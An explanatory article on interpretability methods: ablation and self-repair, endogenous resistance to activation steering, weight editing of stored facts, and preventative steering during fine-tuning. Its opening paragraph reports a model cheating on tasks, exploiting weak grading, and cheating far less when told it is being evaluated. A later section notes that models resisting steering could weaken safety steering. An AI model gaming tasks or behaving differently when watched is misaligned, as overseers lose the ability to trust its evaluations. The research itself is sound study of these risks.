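*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the prompt included one more line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than Opus 5.5 on a set of honeypots, tasks designed to tempt a model to cheat, but seemed to exploit weak grading about as often elsewhere.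 These results are tentative because they come from a few days' work, and the added line was tested on only one task. Adding a line avoids the risk of damaging the model by steering, but the line may have worked partly by reminding the model that its conduct mattered. Anthropic similarly suggested that when Sonnet 4.5 noticed a test, this might have reminded it of its ethical principles, without any deliberate deception.

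## Removing a component while later layers are frozen, then free to respond

An important component can look minor when researchers remove it, because later layers may partly compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. To measure self-repair, researchers remove the component twice, once with all later activations frozen at their original values and once with the later layers free to respond.

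### Direct and total effects

When a component is removed and everything else is frozen, the output loses only that component's own contribution. This change is called the direct effect. When the later layers are free to respond, the change also includes their response and is called the total effect.

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a score of 5.0, made up of these contributions:

| Contribution to the score | Intact model | Layer removed, later layers frozen | Layer removed, later layers free |
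|---|---|---|---|
| The removed layer | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A later attention layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| A later MLP | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total score | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Removing the component lowers the score by 2.0 when the later layers are frozen and by 0.6 when they are free to respond, so their response recovers 1.4, or 70% of the loss. Part of this recovery comes from the attention layer, which adds more to the score after the removal. The rest comes from the MLP, which was lowering the score and now lowers it less.

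The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. An early layer may add almost nothing directly to the final score but supply information that later layers need.

### The Hydra effect

In 2022 Wang and colleagues found "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 small that became more active when other heads were removed. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had been trained without dropout.

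Researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with what it had produced on other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the correct answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

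Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed attention layer accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. Nearly all the compensation at that depth came from MLPs that normally lower the most likely token's score and lowered it less after the removal.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used general text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in many later heads of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others removing the head raised the correct answer's score.

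### Normalization and erasure

Some of this compensation requires no response from any later attention head or MLP. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and each remaining contribution has a larger effect on the scores.

For example, suppose the stream is (4, 3), which has length 5, and the correct answer's score is the first number divided by the length, or 0.8. Removing a head that contributed (2, 0) leaves (2, 3). If the researcher freezes the divisor at 5, the score falls to 0.4. If the divisor is free to change, it becomes about 3.6 and the score is about 0.55, so normalization alone reverses almost 40% of the drop.

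Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of the normalization factor by freezing everything else after the removed head. They estimate that changes in this factor offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as rough.

They traced another part of the self-repair to a small number of neurons in later MLPs. These neurons normally cancel some of what the head writes, and they cancel less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most important such neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons responsible differed between prompts, which makes it hard to disable self-repair by removing a fixed set of them.

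### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. In their view, later components already oppose the removed component in the intact model, and removing it only releases that opposition.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of only deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer and fitted a straight line:

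contribution = *a* + γλ

If *a* is 0.2 and γ is −1, the component lowers the score by 0.8 in the intact model, lowers it by 0.3 at half signal strength, and raises it by 0.2 when the signal is gone. A dormant backup would instead stay flat until the signal had weakened enough, then switch on. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in the example. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at intermediate strengths left out of the fit, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

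This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models, but it comes from one task and one answer token. The researchers had also chosen components whose output was associated with words for truth or falsehood. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. This is plausibly because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

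A newer study, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), attributes less of the repair to heads that stop suppressing the answer. Removing ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 points of repair, of which 0.32 came from heads that had been suppressing the answer, 0.51 from a backup response in later components, and the rest from normalization. These results do not rule out the straight-line account, because a component that increasingly supports the answer as the signal weakens would also have a negative slope.

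Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without any intervention. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often pushed in the direction of what was removed. They suggest that this opposition could be why features need such extreme values to steer a model, as in Golden Gate Claude, but they did not test this.

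### Why one removal is not enough

A single ablation can be misleading, as with the heads that Wang and colleagues studied. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads help write that name to the output, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29.

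The lead survives because eight backup heads increase their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers but froze the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. This confirms that the backups' response was preserving the behaviour. Removing both groups did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each group alone.

Testing heads one at a time can therefore miss both groups, because the backups take over when the name-movers are removed and do little otherwise. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show more generally that the effects of removing components one at a time need not predict the effect of removing them together. In the same GPT-2 task, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads reduced the lead by less than replacing only the 26 heads thought to perform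 the task.

Gong and colleagues address this by removing the known heads first, then looking for other heads whose removal now matters more than before. This method scored 0.941 at distinguishing the known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. Someone still has to identify the first group of heads, and a developer who wants to eliminate a behaviour may have to repeat the procedure several times. Further training could also restore the behaviour by other routes.

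Some behaviours may have no such backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the components that four models used to distinguish living from non-living things and found no strong, compact replacement. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly across the network.

### Activations the network never produces

A more basic objection is that ablation, like strong steering, can produce activations the network never learned to handle, so the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda raise this concern about their own results, because the normalization effect seems to be a by-product of how the model rescales its activations.

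Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways replacing an activation can harm performance. The replacement deletes information, which is the effect the researcher wants to study, but it can also insert false information. If a head's replacement output comes from a sentence about Paul, later layers may process the prompt as if it mentioned Paul. Setting the output to zero can cause the same problem if zero is an unusual value for that head.

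The method replaces a component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least. This removes as much information about the input as the usual methods do, so any extra damage from those methods must come from misleading the later layers. On the task with Mary and John, the median component's measured importance was 11% of that found by zeroing the output, 33% of that found by replacing it with average values, and 18% of that found by replacing it with outputs from other prompts. Later layers can still compensate, so a small effect under this method does not prove that a component is unimportant.

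Researchers can also freeze normalization during an ablation or use path patching to limit which later components the change reaches. Freezing normalization raised Gong and colleagues' score for identifying backups from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the backups they found.

It is less clear how often unnatural activations lead to wrong conclusions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions moved activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that the model does not normally use. For learned interventions, they propose a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), at most 0.8% of successful standard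 interventions in unmodified models depended on later activity outside its normal range. This result is reassuring about patching, but it does not cover zeroing.

Self-repair can also occur when a component's output is distorted rather than removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found it in Pythia-410M after crudely rounding the weights of selected heads to 4 bits.

### Resisting steering in the written answer

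Models can also recover from an intervention while writing an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them with autoencoder features unrelated to those subjects. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, although the steering was still on.

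The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. They counted cases in which the model openly restarted its answer and the last attempt was better than the first. This happened in 3.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's steered answers and in fewer than 1% of the other models' answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The larger model may do this more because of its size, architecture or training, but the study's results are not enough to determine which.

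To find the components responsible, the team compared Llama's activations on answers paired with the right question and with the wrong one, and found 26 features that differed. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful restart from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but most of the restarts still occur without them.

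Unlike self-repair, which takes place within a single forward pass, a restart happens over many tokens, so the model can read its own mistake. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time and nearly always improved. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted 2% to 3% of the time and improved in only about half of those cases. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model can't detect the steering.

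The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The team rated the relevance of steered continuations that followed different kinds of text. The average rating was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a restart. Earlier on-topic text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. For the rest, the correction itself may provide especially useful context, or other internal mechanisms may help.

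Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it went off-topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. More frequent restarts might help a model resist someone who tampers with its activations, but they could also weaken steering that a developer uses for safety. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering related to harmful content, honesty or awareness of being tested, so the size of that risk is unknown.

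## Rewriting a stored fact

Most of the interventions described so far change activations temporarily, whereas an edit to the weights stays in the model and in every copy of it. Developers would like to use such edits to correct wrong or outdated facts without retraining, and researchers use them to test ideas about where a model stores what it knows. Removing a whole field of knowledge requires different methods from replacing single facts.

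In the best-known demonstration, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed the weights of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome (*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*). When asked how to reach the tower from Berlin, the edited model described a train journey to Rome. It also put the tower right across from the Vatican. Neither answer simply repeats the sentence the researchers used to make the edit.

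### Tracing where the model recalls a fact

To decide which weights to change, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

1. In the first run, the model answers "Paris" and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "Eiffel Tower", so the model gets the answer wrong.
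3. In the third, the researcher keeps the noise but restores one saved activation, at one layer and one token.

If the probability of "Paris" is 0.8 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.5 in the third, then restoring the activation raised the probability by 0.4 from the second run to the third. Researchers call this increase the activation's indirect effect.

The team mapped 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL this way, layer by layer and token by token, and two places stood out. One was in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was in earlier layers at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". Attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so at this token the model has no information about the rest of the prompt. It seems to retrieve facts about the tower before it processes the words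 that determine which fact is needed.

The team then repeated the third run with the MLPs at that token frozen at their noisy values. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers now helped much less, while restoring one in higher layers still helped. This suggests that MLPs in the middle layers turn a representation of the subject into facts about it, and attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

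However, the map is less precise than it looks. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original procedure restored ten consecutive layers at once and assigned the effect to the middle one.

### Writing a new value into an MLP

Inside an MLP, the second matrix, W, turns a long vector into the output. Meng and colleagues treat the long vector as a key, *k*, and the output as a value, *v* = W*k*. The key identifies the subject and the value contains facts about it. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.) Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes W in one layer so that the subject's key produces a new value:

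W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

Λ = (*v*\* − W*k*\*) / ((C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *k*\* is the key for the subject. The researcher takes the average key at the subject's last token over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject.
- *v*\* is the new value. The researcher finds it by gradient descent, looking for an MLP output that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rome". A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.
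- W*k*\* is the value that the key produces now, so *v*\* − W*k*\* is the change needed.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text. It records which directions the model's keys commonly use. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the column Λ by the row (C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ gives a matrix the size of W.

The added matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. The denominator in Λ scales the update so that W′*k*\* equals *v*\* exactly.

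Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every key produces itself as its value. The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and its new value should be (0, 2). The change needed is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and the denominator is 1, so Λ is (−1, 2). The added matrix has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), so W′ has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The key (1, 0) now produces (0, 2).

But the edit also affects other facts. The key (0.6, 0.8) used to give (0.6, 0.8) and now gives (0, 2), the same value as the edited key. If this were the key for the Louvre, the model would now place the Louvre in Rome as well. The edit changes the output for any key *k* by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*, which measures how much *k* overlaps with the direction of the edit. Here the overlap is 0.6, so the output changes by 0.6 × (−1, 2) = (−0.6, 1.2). Only keys perpendicular to that direction, such as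 (0, 1), keep their old values.

C reduces this interference for common keys. If the sample contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times, the common key now gives about (0.51, 0.98) instead of the (0, 2) it gave after the simpler update. But much of the damage moves to the rarer key (0, 1), which the simpler update left alone and which now gives (0.64, −0.28).

### What the first tests measured

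Meng and colleagues built a dataset of 21,919 false facts, CounterFact, to test whether an edit reaches paraphrases without spreading to similar subjects. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris, the old answer should remain more probable. The table gives the percentage of successes for GPT-J over 2,000 facts, edited one at a time.

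| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new fact, but the model also applied it to most neighbouring subjects. Limiting the weight changes reduced this spread, but the edit then often failed on paraphrases. ROME did well on both neighbouring subjects and paraphrases. In a separate comparison, 15 volunteers found text generated after ROME edits more consistent with the new fact, though somewhat less fluent, than text generated after fine-tuning with limited weight changes.

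These scores are easier to achieve than they may appear, because a model passes if "Rome" is more likely than "Paris", even if it would write something else.

### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit it

Meng and colleagues saw the edits as evidence that causal tracing had correctly located the stored fact. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalized best when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Causal tracing had identified the same region.

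*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results for GPT-J's layers with how well edits to those layers worked for individual facts from CounterFact. The correlation was near zero for several editing methods, including ROME. Tracing also placed a substantial share of facts outside the layers that these methods normally edit, yet editing the usual layers could still change those facts.

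The two results are compatible. Middle layers can be good places to edit on average even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show which layer is best for changing it. The residual stream probably explains why. Tracing finds activations that carry the current answer, whereas an edit only has to add a strong enough new value to the stream at some point before attention copies the information onward. Meng and colleagues had suggested that any middle layer could store any fact. Later layers may also partly compensate for an edit, which tracing the original answer would not reveal.

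The choice of layer can still matter. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose which layers to edit for each fact, rewarding it when editing only those layers works better than editing all the candidates. This improved an existing method's results by 8.48% on average while changing half as many layers. Eskandar and colleagues also choose layers for each fact, using a statistical measure of how strongly a layer's activations depend on the input and relate to the output. They report gains of up to 14% in average accuracy, although their method also differs from earlier ones in other ways. Neither method uses causal tracing to choose layers.

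### Writing thousands of facts at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J).

For each fact, MEMIT first finds a residual stream vector at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. The difference between this vector and the current one is the change that layers 3 to 8 must produce together. MEMIT adds a sixth of this change at layer 3, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, so each layer contributes about the same amount. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that the method must collect the keys again after each step because changing an earlier MLP changes the activations that every later MLP reads.

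Within a layer, MEMIT computes one update for all the facts:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the changes needed in their values. C₀ is the average of *kk*ᵀ over a sample of ordinary keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. Unlike ROME's edit, MEMIT's is a compromise between old and new values. In the Eiffel Tower example, if C₀ is the identity matrix, the edited key gives (0.5, 1), halfway between its old value and the intended one.

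Meng and colleagues tested 10,000 edits to GPT-J on zsRE, a set of factual questions. After MEMIT wrote them all in one batch, the new answer was the model's top prediction for 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME made the same edits one after another, it succeeded on 21.0% of the original questions, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

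### Damage from repeated edits

In practice, corrections arrive over time, so a developer cannot collect them all before making the first edit. Each later edit is computed for a model that earlier edits have already changed, and small amounts of interference accumulate.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME and MEMIT to make repeated edits to GPT-J. With both methods, the edits increasingly affected neighbouring facts. A single ROME edit also sometimes disabled the whole model. MEMIT was more robust to such edits and degraded the model more slowly, but some of its edits failed.

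The damage varies between models. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. In GPT-J, MEMIT made the new answer more likely than the old one in 98.6% of cases. In Llama 3 8B, it did so in 65.7%, and neighbouring subjects kept their original answer in 51.6%. Since the score compares two answers, a model with random preferences would get about 50%. Llama's results on general language tests also fell rapidly towards zero.

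### Protecting old facts with a null space

AlphaEdit is designed to prevent this damage by allowing only updates that don't affect a sample of existing knowledge. If the columns of K₀ are the keys of facts to preserve, an update Δ leaves their values unchanged when ΔK₀ = 0. Fang and colleagues describe such an update as lying in the null space of K₀.

The method collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and calculates which directions the keys leave almost unused. From these it builds a matrix P that removes everything else from an update. The edited weights then satisfy:

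(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The method computes Δ much as MEMIT does, but adds terms that keep the update small and preserve the facts written by earlier edits. P depends only on the preserved knowledge, so a developer calculates it only once per model. Eskandar and colleagues estimate that collecting the necessary statistics for Llama 3 8B takes about 56 hours on one A100 processor.

In the small example, suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the only key to preserve. The unused direction is the perpendicular one, (0.8, −0.6). If we ignore the term that keeps the update small, the new matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (2, −0.5). The table compares this update with the two versions of ROME's update.

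| Key | Original value | ROME, C is the identity | ROME, C favours (0.6, 0.8) | Null-space update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (0.6, 0.8), preserved | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) | (0.51, 0.98) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), not preserved | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, −0.28) | (0.75, −0.5) |

The null-space update protects the chosen key perfectly but changes the unprotected one the most. One preserved fact has used up half of the available directions, and a second one pointing elsewhere would leave none. Real models have thousands of directions, but 100,000 varied facts can use all of them to some extent. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the keys use it, is below 0.01, so the protection is approximate in practice.

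AlphaEdit nevertheless works much better than the earlier methods. After the same 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 98.9% of original prompts and 94.2% of paraphrases, and the model kept its general ability even after 3,000 edits. But the share of neighbouring subjects that kept their original answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Facts about these subjects are the hardest to protect, probably because their keys are similar to the edited ones.

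Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same three scores. But when they measured how well Llama 3 8B's longer texts matched the new facts, they got 3.4 instead of the published 32.4. AlphaEdit's advantage also carried over unevenly to newer models, which they attribute partly to differences in architecture.

They then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Extensive editing also reduced general ability and changed which requests the models refused, even though none of the edits concerned refusal. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they made 20,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B. With existing methods, the model lost both general knowledge and earlier edits after about 5,000.

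### When the model must write its own answer

Many editing tests use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens while scoring the later ones. Suppose the new answer is "New York City". The test gives the model "New" before checking whether it predicts "York", and "New York" before checking "City". A model that would have begun with "Paris" can still predict two of the three words correctly. The test also fixes the answer's length, so it doesn't check whether the model would stop in the right place.

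Yang and colleagues (2025) found that success fell sharply when models had to generate their own answers. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, measured both kinds of success after 1,000 edits made one at a time. The facts came from a corrected version of MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that require one or more facts. GLIME is the team's method. The table shows the percentage of edited facts that the model got right when asked with the original prompt.

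| Model | Method | Answer tokens supplied | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaEdit | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GLIME | 93.7 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GLIME | 95.8 | 77.2 |

On Qwen, AlphaEdit looks slightly better than GLIME when the test supplies tokens, but GLIME gets almost four times as many answers right when the model writes freely.

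Free-generation scores also depend on the test. On zsRE, Jung and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer in 53.8% of cases after 743 AlphaEdit edits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, got 18.7% from Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits. They let the model's output run to its natural end and used another model to grade the answer, whereas Jung and colleagues' figure comes from matching text. The two studies also used different numbers of edits and versions of Llama, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gap.

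Li and colleagues argue that an edited fact may be present in the weights without reliably affecting what the model writes. Editing raises the probability of the new answer after a fixed text. In use, the model writes its own text before answering, which can lead it back to the old answer.

To test this, they followed AlphaEdit with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several complete answers to each edited question and training reinforced the better ones. The edited model's success rate rose from 18.7% to 50.4%, while the same training raised the unedited model's only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the training alone did not produce the gain. This is good evidence that the edits had made the right answers easier to reach, but weaker evidence that the model had already stored them properly. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, and an unedited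 model would rarely give the new ones.

The extra reinforcement learning did not repair the damage to other knowledge. The score on related but unedited facts fell from 38.6% to 6.3% after AlphaEdit, and was 5.4% after the reinforcement learning.

### Facts that should change with the edit

Editing one fact often fails to change the facts that follow from it. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would also be in Italy, and Rome would have one more famous landmark. Meng and colleagues acknowledged in the original study that ROME's edits work in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. In the Eiffel Tower example, the edit changes the value for the tower's key, but a question about Rome's landmarks produces a different key.

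Questions that combine facts are also difficult. To say which country the tower is in, the model could first recall that the tower is in Rome and then that Rome is in Italy. But it may have learned the link between the tower and France directly, and an edit to the tower's city may not change that link.

After their 1,000 edits, Jung and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions that required an edited fact as one step in a chain. With AlphaEdit, the model answered 7.9% of these questions correctly, although it gave 60.4% of the edited facts correctly when asked directly. With GLIME, the figures were 18.4% and 83.0%. Some of this gap would exist without editing, because the model must also know the other facts in the chain and combine them correctly.

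GLIME did better on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts, answering 63.3% correctly, compared with 43.4% for AlphaEdit. The four options were the old answer, the new one, an unrelated one and a statement of uncertainty. Recognizing a new fact among four options is easier than using it in a chain of reasoning.

### Training the edit or storing it outside the model

The more successful methods of 2026 rely less on a single calculated change to W. GLIME fine-tunes the MLPs in layers 4 to 8. It trains the model on the new fact, on a few earlier edits to prevent forgetting, and on pairs of better and worse answers to unrelated prompts to preserve normal behaviour. It also removes the part of each update that would interfere with earlier ones, much as AlphaEdit does. Without the training on unrelated prompts, the multiple-choice score fell from 63.3% to 1.4%, although the model still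 recalled 82.6% of the edited facts when asked directly.

Li and colleagues' method, EtCon, first fine-tunes selected MLPs on the model's own reasoning followed by the new answer. It limits how far each edit can change the model, then applies the reinforcement learning described above. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the model freely generated the new answer in 69.4% of cases, compared with 15.9% for AlphaEdit. The score on related facts fell only from 28.5% to 24.4%.

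General benchmarks can hide the damage that remains. The following percentages are for Llama 3.1 8B after Jung and colleagues made a long series of edits to it.

| Test | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns (Winogrande) | 74.8 | 50.0 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 80.2 | 24.4 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Mathematics (MathQA) | 39.0 | 17.8 | 40.4 | 41.2 |
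| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 50.3 | 0.0 | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 53.2 | 18.4 | 48.1 | 48.6 |

MEMIT reduced the model to guessing on the first two tests, while AlphaEdit and GLIME mostly preserved its abilities. But when the model wrote free-form answers to factual questions unrelated to the edits, AlphaEdit scored only 20.9% and GLIME 37.9%. GRACE, which keeps the original weights and stores edits in an added module, scored 71.4%, but the model produced the new facts in only 3.5% of its free-form answers about them. GLIME's results are a less reliable guide to practice beyond the tested conditions of up to 5,000 edits on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

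Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model new facts when they are needed. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, introduced LightEdit, which stores edits as text in an external memory. For each question, LightEdit retrieves possible matches and uses a classifier to select the relevant ones. It adds those facts to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. If nothing is relevant, the original model answers as usual.

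On RIPE, a dataset that tests how new facts affect related ones, LightEdit scored 98.5% for the edits themselves, 96.3% for generalization and 99.8% for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. AlphaEdit scored 98.3%, 48.2% and 28.6% on the same measures. These figures do not separate supplied tokens from free generation, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. LightEdit also leaves the old facts in the weights, so it lacks the permanence that makes weight editing attractive.

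## Steering a model while it is being fine-tuned

Developers can influence a model's weights by adding a steering vector to its activations during fine-tuning, which changes what the model learns. They usually do this to stop the model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data, such as the broadly harmful behaviour that Betley and colleagues' models learned from insecure code.

Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in 2025. The developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. For example, to keep a model from becoming sycophantic, the developer steers it toward sycophancy during training. The vector is a difference between average activations, as in contrastive activation addition.

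### Why adding a trait can keep it out

Suppose a model's activations start with a projection of 0 onto the direction for sycophancy, and the model would fit the fine-tuning data best with a projection of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to produce this shift, which remains after training. If the developer adds a vector that supplies the 3 during fine-tuning, the model already fits this part of the data, so training doesn't push the weights to produce the shift. When the developer removes the vector after training, the projection returns to 0.

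If the vector adds *s* and the weights produce *w*, the training error in this example is (*w* + *s* − 3)², which is smallest when *w* = 3 − *s*.

| Method | Shift the weights learn | Projection when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then subtract 3 at run time | 3 | 0 |
| Add 3 during fine-tuning | 0 | 0 |
| Add 5 during fine-tuning | −2 | −2 |
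| Subtract 2 during fine-tuning | 5 | 5 |

Preventative steering keeps the trait out of the weights, so the finished model needs no extra code to suppress it at run time by subtracting the vector.

Subtracting the vector during fine-tuning can increase the misalignment it is meant to prevent, because training adjusts the weights to compensate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a harmful persona during training raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

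Real models seem to overshoot, as in the row where the vector supplies 5. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately "evil" answers and measured which way training pushed the activations. Training pushed them towards the trait without steering, but away from it with the vector at a strength of 2. When the vector was removed after training, the steered model's projection onto the trait's direction was 7.0 lower than the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had raised it by 5.7.

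This overshoot appears to provide much of the protection. The training error was lowest at a strength of 0.75, where the vector supplied roughly what was needed to fit the data. At a strength of 1, the trained model still scored 63.3 out of 100 for "evil", compared with 91.7 without steering. The score fell to 33.3 at a strength of 2 and 2.8 at 9. A random vector of the same length as the strength-2 vector left 98% of the trait, so disturbing the activations was not enough to suppress it.

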